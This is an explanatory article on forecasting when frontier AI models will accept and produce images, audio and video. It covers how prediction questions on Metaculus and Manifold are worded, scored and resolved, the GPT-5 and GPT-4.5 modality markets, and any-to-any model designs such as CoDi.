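# Forecasting when frontier AI models will see, hear, speak and make video

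## What a modality target is and how a forecast on it is settled

A modality target is a forecast event that depends on what kind of data an artificial intelligence model can accept or produce. Examples are "the next GPT will accept video" and "by 2028 a model will make a full-length film from one prompt". The kinds of data, or modalities, are text, image, audio and video, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal. Most of these forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026.

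Most of the difficulty in settling a forecast on a modality target comes from the target's wording, even when the check looks as simple as whether the model accepts a video file. Knowing roughly how a model processes pictures and sound helps in interpreting that wording.

### Input and output

A model that can read images may not be able to generate them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the forecasting site Metaculus treated the two abilities separately in its question *Will GPT-4 input and/or output images?* The question had four possible outcomes (input only, output only, both, neither), and Metaculus settled it as input only on 14 March 2023. A question on whether GPT-4 would be "multimodal" would not have distinguished image input from image output. Some newer models also accept more modalities than they produce. For example, *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) presents a model that takes in all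 four modalities and "emits text only".

Official documents can also conflict about a single product line. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the 2026 launch post, describes a model that can "create anything from any input", starting with video output and adding image and audio output later. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists audio among the inputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, the developer page for a version released on 27 August 2026, lists audio as unsupported.

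| Modality | Gemini Omni Flash (Google DeepMind, May 2026) | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google Cloud, August 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | input | input and output |
| Image | input | input only |
| Audio | input; output as a video's soundtrack | not supported |
| Video | input and output | input and output |

The developer page gives a maximum length for video with audio, so its audio entry probably refers to standalone sound files. Still, someone settling the question "Does Gemini Omni accept audio?" could find Google sources supporting either answer.

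### How a language model takes in pictures and sound

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. For the model to take a picture as input, developers have to convert the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a common method. An encoder (one for vision, another for sound) converts the raw data into numbers, a small network called a projector translates those numbers into the language model's format, and the language model processes the result alongside the text.

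NVIDIA's vision encoder cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. A 512-by-512-pixel image gives 1,024 patches, which are then compressed fourfold to 256 tokens. The audio encoder produces about 12.5 tokens per second of sound. Video arrives as a series of still frames, which the encoder merges in pairs, and the model receives the frames and soundtrack interleaved in chronological order. *OmniScope* (2026) describes the same parts as typical of models that take both sound and video, and adds that the number of tokens grows rapidly with a video's length.

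That growth is why these models usually see only a sample of the frames. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer guide to its Gemini models, gives figures as of September 2026. By default, Gemini receives one frame per second. Each frame takes 258 tokens (66 at low resolution), and each second of audio takes 32. With some overhead, the total at high resolution is about 300 tokens per second, or about 1.08 million per hour. A model with room for a million tokens can therefore take about one hour of video, or three hours at low resolution.

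Google warns that a model that samples frames from a video can miss fast action. *OmniEncoder* (2026) reports that models usually process video at one or two frames per second and audio at 25, and proposes a single encoder that handles both at 25. Google's "agentic" mode instead lets the model choose which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate, which uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos. "Accepts video" is therefore a weak claim to forecast, because a model that receives only one frame per second satisfies it while missing anything that happens between frames.

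### How models make images and video

Most image and video generators use diffusion. In training, developers gradually add random noise to images or clips, and a network learns to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. *AttentionBender* (2026) calls diffusion the dominant architecture for image and video generation. It explains that the network treats a video clip as one block, with a sequence of frames in addition to the height and width that an image has.

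*On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) divides a typical text-to-video system, which generates a clip from a written description, into three parts. A text encoder turns the description into numbers. A transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, removes noise over many steps, guided by those numbers. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. The transformer works on a compressed version of the clip because processing every pixel would take far more computation.

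The alternative is to generate images the way language models generate text. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), a survey, describes models that convert every modality into one sequence of tokens and predict the next token, whether it stands for a word or part of an image. Some models combine the two approaches. The model in *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) first predicts 729 tokens that determine the content of a 384-by-384-pixel image, then uses a diffusion model to add the fine detail.

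### Native handling and second models

A model handles a modality natively when it does the work itself instead of passing it to a separate model or tool. Users may not be able to tell the difference. A chat product can appear to draw when its language model has only written a prompt and sent it to an image generator. It can also appear to listen when a speech recogniser has first transcribed the speech, so the language model never receives the tone of voice.

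In May 2026, Google's guide directed developers who wanted to generate video to Veo, a model separate from Gemini. At that point, the outcome of a forecast that "Gemini will make video" would have depended on whether its rules counted Veo. By September, the same line in the guide pointed to Gemini Omni Flash.

There is no agreed definition of "native" support for a modality. *AR-Omni* (2026) reports that most models labelled "omni" still depend on extra expert components for anything other than text, and it presents a model that produces text, images and speech with a single decoder. *LongCat-Next* (2026) similarly contrasts "language-plus-auxiliary" designs with a model in which text, images and audio are all tokens under one training objective. NVIDIA uses the term more loosely. It describes Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as the first of its series to "natively support audio inputs", although the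 model's audio encoder came from a separate speech model and was later trained together with the rest. Both usages are defensible, so a question that says "natively" without defining it leaves the decision to whoever settles it.

### How a forecast question works

A binary question resolves as Yes or No, and each forecaster gives a probability of Yes. A date question resolves to a date, and each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. For date questions, Metaculus displays the median and the two quartiles of the combined forecast. Suppose the question is when a frontier model will first make a full-length film, and the lower quartile is March 2028, the median January 2030 and the upper quartile June 2034. Together, the forecasters then give a 25% chance that this happens before March 2028, a 50% chance that it happens before January 2030, and a 25% chance that it happens after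 June 2034. The median alone would not show that the quartiles are more than six years apart.

The main forecast Metaculus shows is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In the site's own example, one user at 80% and another at 60% produce a community prediction of 70%. When a third user forecasts 20%, it drops to 60%, whereas a plain average would drop to 53%. Using the median limits the effect of a single outlier. The community prediction still changes as users revise their forecasts, so it means little without a date.

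Manifold is a market where users bet with mana, a play currency they cannot convert to cash. The price serves as the probability, so at 75% a trader pays about 75 mana for shares that return 100 if the answer is Yes. Scott Alexander's *Prediction Market FAQ* explains why prices can be read this way. If shares in an event certain to happen cost 20 cents on the dollar, anyone could quintuple their money by buying them, and the buying would push the price up until the bargain was gone. This holds only if enough traders have enough at stake. In a market with little money in it, one large bet can skew the price for a while, as Manifold acknowledges.

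Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide a question's outcome. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and only its administrators can apply them. Under Metaculus' *Question Checklist*, a question tracks the true answer, not merely what a named source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing*, the site turns down questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless they are important enough. This favours rules that someone can check against an announcement or a leaderboard over rules that call for a jury. The same wording can carry different risks on Manifold, where the person who created the market settles it, may use their own judgement, and may even choose a percentage between No and Yes. Moderators there step in only in exceptional cases.

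Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Neither kind of question gets an answer or counts towards anyone's score. For example, a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026 was annulled because, unknown to the author, Facebook already had one. A modality target could be annulled for a similar reason if a developer releases video output as a limited preview months before the official launch.

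### Availability, quality and ranking

The rules for modality targets come in three kinds. Imagine that a company releases a Model X in 2028, and that three people write questions about its video output:

- **Availability criterion** (the model offers the modality at all): "Yes if, before 1 January 2029, any paying customer can get a video clip out of Model X."
- **Quality criterion** (the output reaches a stated standard): "Yes if, before 1 January 2029, Model X makes ten two-minute clips from prompts published in advance, and three named judges find no visible error in at least eight."
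- **Ranking criterion** (the model leads a named benchmark or leaderboard): "Yes if Model X stands first on a named text-to-video leaderboard at noon UTC on 31 December 2028."

Suppose that Model X makes jerky five-second clips and that every rival does worse. The availability and ranking questions resolve Yes, and the quality question resolves No. If a better rival appears in mid-December, the ranking question resolves No instead, even though Model X has not changed.

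Under a ranking criterion, the result depends on the competition as much as on the model. If the leaderboard is a blind-vote arena, where people choose between two unlabelled outputs, it also depends on the voters' taste. An availability criterion takes the least work to settle, but it is the most open to disputes over whether previews, regional launches and second models count. A quality criterion usually comes closest to what a reader of the forecast wants to know. It is also the hardest to write, because someone has to define a visible error in advance.

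### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. For a forecaster who says 80%:

If the event happens: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
If it does not: (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's scores are averaged over many questions. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is often used as a baseline but is easy to beat. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 30% of binary questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. A forecaster who knew only that and always said 30% would score about 0.21.

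*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an older review by the platform, discusses whether a score of 0.207 on binary AI questions is near chance, and concludes that the forecasts were useful but not perfect. That score looks like modest skill compared with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. But if AI questions resolved Yes about as often as other questions, it is hardly better than always forecasting the base rate. For comparison, the community prediction scored 0.108 on questions across all subjects that resolved in 2021.

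Metaculus instead ranks its users by scores based on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened (*Scores FAQ*). Both the log score and the Brier score are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe, but the log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out wrong loses a further 2.3 points on the log score but only about 0.02 on the Brier score.

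### How often questions fail

Even carefully written questions sometimes have to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. They estimate a rate of 3.9% for questions written by their own automatic system, based on three failures in a hand-checked sample of 100. The interval around that estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system's true rate may be no lower than Metaculus'. In all three failures, the data source meant to settle the question did not provide the information needed.

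On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a proposed outcome becomes final unless someone challenges it. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%, though those markets carried 8.6% of the money traded. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.5% for all proposals to UMA, the service that Polymarket uses to settle its markets. Both figures are far lower than the 8% on Metaculus, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because a challenged market usually still gets a result and an annulled question does not. Polymarket also covers a very different mix of subjects. In the full sample of 802,863 markets, 83% share their wording with other markets apart from dates and numbers, and many are bets on whether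 a cryptocurrency will rise in the next 15 minutes. Neither study gives a separate rate for questions about AI.

For modality targets, the dispute rate by source is more informative than the overall rate. Mahrous and Di Pietro found disputes in 0.08% of markets that settle from an automatic price feed, 0.66% of those that rely on the description alone, and 1.01% of those with no identifiable source. The rate was 3.79% for markets that use entertainment-industry references such as box-office trackers, but there were only 475 of these. By analogy, a ranking criterion tied to a public leaderboard should cause fewer disputes than a quality criterion that depends on someone's opinion of a clip.

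Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules also went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with those with none, but among markets with such clauses, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro suspect that rule writers add these clauses when they already expect a dispute, which would make a single such clause a warning sign.

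## Images, audio and video in the next GPT: forecasts from GPT-4 to GPT-6

Forecasters have long tried to predict which modalities OpenAI's next numbered GPT model would add, but the models' modalities have changed less than forecasters expected. GPT-4 accepted images but did not produce them, and the same is true of the versions of GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI sells to developers. ChatGPT, however, can produce pictures and reply aloud. A forecast about "the next GPT" can therefore look very good or very bad, depending on whether the name refers to the model or the product.

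### The GPT-4 question

Forty people forecast the Metaculus question on GPT-4 and images, which resolved in March 2023 as input only. Their combined forecast earned a Baseline Score of −17.3 and a Peer Score of 3.2.

The Baseline Score is a version of the log score in which 0 is the result of treating every outcome as equally likely and 100 is the maximum. For a yes/no item, a forecaster who gives probability p to the true answer throughout earns:

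Baseline Score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A constant forecast of 44% on the true answer scores about −17, so the forty forecasters together did slightly worse than if they had forecast 50%. The Peer Score compares a forecast with those of the other participants, and the average score is 0, so the combined forecast's 3.2 was a little better than the typical individual's. One question is too little to judge anyone's skill, but these forecasters clearly did not anticipate the answer.

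### The GPT-5 market

By late 2024, traders on Manifold were much more confident about GPT-5. A market on its capabilities gave these prices:

- **Image modality (output):** 96%
- **Audio modality (input or output):** 96%
- **Video modality (input or output):** 72%

Either direction was enough for audio and video. The image answer required output, presumably because GPT-4 already accepted images.

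These prices probably came from only a few people. All three stayed exactly the same while Manifold's price for a GPT-5 release before January 2025 fell from 11% to 3%. In an active market, at least one would normally have moved by about a point.

The traders had reasons for confidence. In January 2024, Bill Gates asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the milestones of the next two years. Altman's answer, as quoted in the video *GPT-5: Everything You Need to Know So Far* (2024), began, "Speech in, speech out, images, eventually video." He said that people clearly wanted this and that the response to ChatGPT's image and audio features had been stronger than OpenAI expected. He also acknowledged complaints that the voice feature was too slow and said it would improve that year. In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which it presented as a single model for text, images and sound,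 so a GPT-5 without audio would have looked like a step backwards.

But Altman was talking about two years of work at OpenAI, and he did not promise that one model would do everything. In the same answer, he said that reasoning might be the most important area of progress. In March 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI would release an amazing new model that year, but that he didn't know what the company would call it. This is a problem for any forecast tied to a model's name, because OpenAI could deliver every modality on Altman's list without including most of them in the model it calls GPT-5.

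### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its developer pages for GPT-5 and its successor, *GPT-5* and *GPT-6 Astra*, each have a small table of modalities. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, relays the details for that model from OpenAI's documentation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026.

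| | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | August 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Text | input and output | input and output | input and output |
| Image | input only | input only | input only |
| Audio | not supported | not supported | not supported |
| Video | not supported | not supported | not supported |
| Context window (tokens) | 400,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
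| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $1.25 / $10 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same modalities as OpenAI's specifications. The model accepts text and images and produces only text, with no audio, speech or video in either direction. Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to GPT-6 Astra, may have copied OpenAI's specifications, so this is weak confirmation. It does show that the restriction applies outside OpenAI's own service.

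A modality table doesn't show how well a model handles the data it accepts, and that quality doesn't affect whether the model meets an availability criterion. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, says image input improved a good deal with GPT-5 and reports a score of 84.2% on MMMU, a test of questions that combine text and pictures. OpenAI also removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

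The video entry is also less clear-cut, because OpenAI claims in the launch post that GPT-5 excels on multimodal benchmarks, including "video-based" ones, while its developer page lists video as unsupported. Both could be true if OpenAI cut the videos into still frames and gave those to the model as images. Other companies can do the same. *GPT-5 (by OpenAI)*, a page of user documentation from the creative tool Flora, lists "Video → Text" among GPT-5's modes and suggests asking it to summarise a 30-second product demo. Flora's customers can therefore, in effect, give GPT-5 a video, even though OpenAI's interface would not accept the file.

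A similar loophole exists for images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page marks the endpoints for image generation, video, speech generation and transcription as unsupported for this model (an endpoint is an address to which developers send a particular kind of request). But the same page lists "image_generation" among the supported tools. A developer can therefore ask Astra for a picture and receive one, but the tool makes the image, so Astra's image output is available without being native.

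### Two verdicts on one forecast

Suppose that OpenAI's model page decides the three answers in the GPT-5 market. All three events fail, and the Brier scores are:

Image output and audio: (0.96 − 0)² = 0.92 each
Video: (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52

These are terrible scores, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

If the forecasts are judged by what ChatGPT could do, both 96% forecasts come true. ChatGPT could make images when GPT-5 became its default model, and it had a voice mode, which the launch post mentions in passing. The video forecast is still debatable. A lenient judge could count the video-based benchmarks, while a stricter one would want ChatGPT itself to accept or produce a clip using GPT-5.

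| Answer | Price | Model page decides | ChatGPT decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image output | 96% | No: 0.92 | Yes: 0.002 |
| Audio | 96% | No: 0.92 | Yes: 0.002 |
| Video | 72% | No: 0.52 | Yes: 0.08, or No: 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.03, or 0.17 |

The three forecasts for GPT-5 are among the worst possible or among the best, depending on whether the market's labels refer to a model or an app. The labels don't make this clear, since "Audio Modality (Input or Output)" could describe either. The three answers are also mostly right or wrong together, so they don't amount to three independent successes or failures.

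A careful trader would have included this ambiguity in the price. Let s be the chance that the person settling the market goes by the model page, m the chance that the page lists image output, and c the chance that ChatGPT can make images. The fair price is:

price = s × m + (1 − s) × c

ChatGPT could already make images in 2024, so we can set c to 1. If a trader gave native image output in GPT-5 a 50% chance (m = 0.5), a price of 96% makes sense only if s is 8% or less. So the people who set that price either felt almost sure that GPT-5 itself would produce images or gave very little weight to a strict reading. The first explanation is quite believable after GPT-4o.

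The gap between what the model can do and what the product can do has since widened. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, reports that from 23 September 2026 the three GPT-6 models, including Astra, could power ChatGPT's voice mode. Astra's model page lists no audio, so most likely other software handles the sound while Astra generates the answers. Two weeks later, Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT cambia para siempre*, described a version of ChatGPT with GPT-6 that answers with images, charts and interactive tools. A text-only model can contribute a good deal to such answers by writing code that the app draws as a chart. "GPT-6 can talk and draw" was therefore a fair description of what someone using ChatGPT saw in October 2026, although it was false of GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI documents it.

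### Who made the picture? The GPT-4.5 dispute

Forecasting questions can avoid this problem by counting only native output. The Manifold market *Will OpenAI release true multimodal image generation for GPT-4.5 before 2026?* did this for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. A Yes required strong evidence that GPT-4.5 itself produced the image tokens. Passing a text description to another system did not count, nor did using "a surrogate model such as GPT-4o". The market's probability was 16% in a 2025 snapshot.

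As a definition of "native" this is about as clear as one could ask for. The traders still couldn't agree on whether the event had already happened. In March 2025, just after OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o, one of them pointed out that ChatGPT would also make pictures with GPT-4.5 selected. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only GPT-4o. The traders then had to work out from the outside which model was drawing, and they went through several kinds of evidence:

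- **Precedent.** Chatbots had long sent image requests to a separate generator. Microsoft's Bing had called on DALL-E, OpenAI's older image model, in this way.
- **Comparison.** One trader proposed giving the same request to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and looking for clear differences. Some people on Twitter were already claiming that GPT-4.5's pictures were better.
- **Scale.** GPT-4.5 was so large that, if it did make images itself, it would be the biggest image generator ever built. Its pictures ought then to be stunning, and the traders saw no sign of that.
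- **Silence.** It seemed odd for OpenAI to release such a feature without announcing it.

One trader spotted a flaw in the comparison. Even if GPT-4.5 handed the work to another model, it might first expand a short request into a longer and better one, which would improve the pictures although the same model drew them. Another trader doubted that any rewriting took place and suspected that ChatGPT simply switched to GPT-4o whenever someone asked for an image. A side-by-side test would give different results under the two explanations, but GPT-4.5 draws nothing in either, so better pictures would not have been enough for a Yes.

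One participant put the chance that GPT-4o was generating the images at 80–90%. The trader who had raised the question came to agree and complained that OpenAI had deceived them. Their conclusion about GPT-4o seems right given the evidence they had, but it rests on plausibility, because no outsider could inspect the system and a developer can swap models behind the same menu entry without telling anyone. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model, which made a late release of the feature even less likely.

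Anyone can check in a minute whether ChatGPT returns an image, as the GPT-5 market requires, but the result reveals little about the model. The GPT-4.5 market depends on whether GPT-4.5 itself produced the image tokens, which would be much more informative, but only OpenAI could check it. The developer's model page is a workable compromise because it is public, refers to a named model, and separates input from output. However, it records what the company offers for sale, which may be less than the model can do.

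A question that relies on the page also has to name the exact model, because OpenAI can use one label for several models. It introduced GPT-5 as a "unified system" with three parts: a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Smaller versions took over once users reached their limits. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 in the ordinary Chat tab is a specially tuned version of Sol, the cheaper model for everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra first appeared in ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's service for longer professional tasks), the coding tool Codex and the developer interface. "Does GPT-6.2 accept audio?" could refer to any of these, so a question with a single answer has to be more specific, such as "Does the model page for gpt-6.2-astra list audio as an input on 31 December 2026?"

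### Lack of ability or a choice?

The strongest GPT models still produce only text, either because OpenAI has been unable to build a flagship model that handles the other modalities well or because it has preferred to leave them to separate models.

The simplest version of the inability explanation fails. OpenAI had shown native image generation in GPT-4o by March 2025, months before GPT-5 came out. It also made video with Sora, a separate generator it has since closed, and its API offers speech, transcription and live conversation through other models. OpenAI therefore has most of the knowledge it would need to combine these abilities in one model.

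A narrower version is more plausible. Perhaps adding speech or image output to a top reasoning model makes it worse at reasoning or much more expensive to train. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 offers a little support for this. In August 2025, the company was still planning to merge its fast model and its reasoning model into one "in the near future", even though both answered in text. Building a flagship model that also had native sound and pictures would have been a bigger job.

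The best evidence for the choice explanation is that OpenAI changed other features between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra while the modalities listed on its developer pages stayed the same. The context window grew from 400,000 tokens to more than a million, and Astra supports five tools that GPT-5 does not, including computer use and a hosted shell for running commands. OpenAI's marketing for GPT-6 Astra likewise highlighted plugins for business software such as Power BI and Oracle Analytics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the later models as "a new standard for professional work" and stresses coding, computer use and lower cost. Customers who want spreadsheets and working code may not care whether the same model can also produce audio. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step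 professional tasks, for less than a third of the cost.

Processing costs may explain some of this. If GPT-6 Astra used about 300 tokens per second of video, a rough estimate based on Google's figures for Gemini, its input limit of 922,000 tokens would hold roughly 51 minutes. Its input price doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of video. Loading a 15-minute clip would cost about $2.70 and a 50-minute one about $18, which is expensive enough to put many customers off.

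Gemini uses 32 tokens per second of audio, so an hour of speech comes to about 115,000 tokens, or $1.15 at Astra's price. The cost of input tokens therefore can't explain why Astra doesn't accept audio files. Speed is a more plausible reason, at least for conversation. People notice even a short delay when talking, so a model that reasons at length before it answers is a poor fit, and Altman had acknowledged in 2024 the complaint that ChatGPT's voice was slow. A separate voice system that can call on a stronger model when needed would get around this problem, and would also fit what Hall reports about ChatGPT Voice.

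Developers might also hold modalities back because they worry about misuse. The maker of the 2024 video guessed that OpenAI would avoid releasing GPT-5 with video and audio before the American election that November, for fear of a backlash over faked voices and personalised persuasion. GPT-5 came out nine months after the election and still had neither, so the election can't explain their absence.

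A product design choice looks like the better explanation, though some engineering difficulty probably lies behind it. The two are hard to separate from outside. For example, if native audio would make Astra slightly worse at coding, leaving it out is a business decision with a technical cause. If ability is the obstacle, the flagship should gain the missing modalities as methods improve, and each new GPT is more likely than the last to have them. If OpenAI prefers a division of labour, the flagship could go without them for several more generations while ChatGPT gets steadily better at talking and drawing. The three flagship releases in the table, over fifteen months, fit the division of labour better.

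## One model that accepts and produces every modality

The GPT-5 market had separate answers for image, audio and video. On another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI announce a multi-modal AI capable of any input-output modality combination*, traders bet on whether OpenAI would put all of them into one system by the end of 2025. Researchers call this an any-to-any model, meaning one that accepts and produces every modality in a stated set. The price was 68% in October 2025. OpenAI had shown most of the required abilities by then, but not in one model, so the question as worded should have resolved No.

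### What the question required

The question requires an AI that can accept any mixture of text, image, audio and video as input and produce any mixture as output. OpenAI has to announce this officially and give "at least some portion of the general public" access, though a slow or staggered release is fine. The market's creator clarified the access condition after a trader asked whether a model available only to Microsoft or other large partners would count. It is still unclear from the rules whether public access also had to begin before the deadline.

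The same trader asked whether GPT-4 already accepted video, since it could take several images. The creator said no, and added that handling images and sound wouldn't be enough either, because video had to have "temporal qualities". This distinction is unclear, since many models advertised as accepting video receive sampled frames and a soundtrack.

With four modalities, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible non-empty sets of inputs and 15 of outputs, which gives 225 combinations. Only 16 of these have a single modality on each side. For a model that accepts a modalities and produces b of them in any mixture:

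combinations = (2ᵃ − 1) × (2ᵇ − 1)

The full count is very sensitive to one missing output. A model that lacks only video output handles 12 of the 16 pairs of one input and one output, but it covers only 15 × 7 = 105 combinations, less than half the total.

Nobody would test all 225 combinations. The question gives nine distinct examples, or 4% of them. Developers' tests are also selective. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, groups its evaluations into "any input to text" and "any input to speech". The first group tests each modality separately and includes a benchmark of prompts that mix images, audio and text. For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind lists five capabilities to evaluate: making video with sound from text; making it from an image; making it from reference material; editing video; and generating images.

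People commonly want about 11 of the 16 single pairs, such as transcribing speech, editing a photo or animating a picture. The other five are image to audio, audio to image, audio to video, video to image and video to audio. These have uses, such as adding a soundtrack to a silent clip, but a developer could easily leave one out without many customers noticing. A more practical question would list the 16 pairs and a few mixtures, and require a public demonstration of each. Under the actual wording, whoever settled the market would probably have looked for the words "any combination" in an OpenAI announcement.

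### The price

An earlier snapshot from Manifold Markets, taken in July 2025, shows a probability of 83% and 38 traders. By October the probability had fallen 15 points to 68%, there were 39 traders, and a figure that is presumably the total amount traded had risen from 2,417 to 2,717 mana. One new trader betting about 300 mana could account for the whole fall. Another participant had remarked, with some surprise, that everyone was buying Yes. If the answer is No, the Brier scores for the July and October probabilities will be 0.69 and 0.46, both of which are poor.

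GPT-4o helps explain the optimism. In May 2024, OpenAI described it as a model that accepted any combination of text, audio, image and video and generated any combination of text, audio and image. Only video output was missing, so the description covered 105 of the 225 input-output combinations. OpenAI released these capabilities in stages, which the question allows. Developers first got text and image input with text output, and image generation followed in March 2025.

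By October 2025, the 68% forecast depended mostly on OpenAI adding video output to a model like GPT-4o within three months. There was little sign that it would. OpenAI made video with a separate model, Sora, and on 16 December 2025 it introduced a separately named image generator, GPT-Image-1.5. That winter, The Decoder's *OpenAI employees hint at a new omni model* reported that staff were asking users what they would want from a new omni model, which might become GPT-4o's successor. Staff probably would not have asked this if OpenAI had just announced an any-to-any model.

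This question can also be read more leniently. Unlike *Will OpenAI release true multimodal image generation for GPT-4.5 before 2026?*, it doesn't forbid one model from passing work to another, so a ChatGPT that accepted and produced every modality might have qualified even if it relied on several models. But OpenAI would still have had to announce such a system, and in 2025 it sold its video generator as a separate product.

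### Three ways to build an any-to-any model

The first method turns everything into one sequence of tokens:

1. Developers train a tokenizer that replaces each small piece of an image or sound with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook.
2. They add those entries to the language model's vocabulary, next to its words.
3. The model learns to predict the next token, whichever modality it belongs to.
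4. A decoder converts the predicted image or sound tokens back into pixels or a waveform.

This design can easily produce mixed outputs, because text, images and speech are all parts of the same sequence. AR-Omni and LongCat-Next work roughly like this. The drawbacks are that the codebook loses detail and images use many tokens. At BLIP3o-NEXT's rate of 729 tokens per image, video at 24 frames per second would take about 17,500 tokens per second of video if the tokenizer didn't compress across frames. This helps explain why such models have produced speech and still images more often than video.

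The second method adds encoders for input and a specialised generator for output to a central language model. Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models use it for speech, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the newest version. One part, the Thinker, reads all the inputs and writes text. A second part, the Talker, receives the text and the Thinker's internal representations, so it can match the tone of the reply to the conversation. The Talker predicts speech tokens, a small add-on network fills in the acoustic detail, and a final network turns the result into sound a fraction of a second at a time.

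Speech needs more tokens than the text it expresses, and the ratio varies by language. Earlier Qwen models sometimes skipped or mispronounced words when the text and speech streams got out of sync. The new version puts both kinds of token in one stream and limits how far the speech can get ahead of the text. At every point, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far must not exceed the ratio for the whole reply. If a reply has 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens, the ratio is five, so the Talker can have produced at most 20 speech tokens after four text tokens.

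Developers can replace the speech generator with a diffusion model to produce images or video. They can also remove the separate encoders on the input side. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes Google's model as "encoder-free", so even a small model meant for laptops can work without them.

### Composable Diffusion

The Manifold question cites a third design, CoDi, from *Any-to-Any Generation via Composable Diffusion* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). CoDi joins four diffusion models, one each for text, images, video and audio, with no language model at the centre. The researchers first trained the four models separately, starting the image model from the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator.

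Each diffusion model learns to remove noise under the guidance of a prompt. In simplified notation, training minimises the average of:

‖ε − ε̂(z, t, C)‖²

Here z is a compressed image, clip, sound or text with noise added, t is the step in the noising process, C is the encoded prompt, ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it.

To accept any input, CoDi needs four prompt encoders whose outputs mean the same thing, so that a photo of a dog, a bark and the word "dog" end up close together. Training on every pair of modalities would take six kinds of paired data, and some pairs, such as images with matching audio, are scarce. Tang and colleagues used text as a bridge. They started from CLIP, an existing model that already matched images with text, froze it, and trained the audio and video encoders to match text too. Audio and images then lined up with each other although no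 one had trained on that pair. CoDi represents a mixed prompt as a weighted average:

C = α₁C(text) + α₂C(image) + α₃C(video) + α₄C(audio), where the weights sum to 1

For mixed output, the diffusion models have to coordinate while they work, or the sound of a door slamming won't coincide with the picture. The researchers added a connection through which each model sees a translated version, V, of what another is generating. For modality A alongside modality B, the quantity to minimise becomes:

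‖ε − ε̂(z_A, V(z_B), t, C)‖²

CoDi learned to connect modalities one pair at a time: images with text, then audio with text, then video with audio. Training on those three pairings also let it generate combinations missing from its training, such as an image, text and audio together. With this approach, the number of training tasks grows linearly with the number of modalities, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

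CoDi's image quality was close to that of the models it was built from. It scored 11.26 on a standard test of generating images from captions, where lower is better, compared with 11.21 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was weaker at text-to-video, scoring 0.289 for how well clips matched their descriptions, behind Video LDM (0.293) and Make-A-Video (0.305). Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe its single-modality results in general as on par with the best or better.

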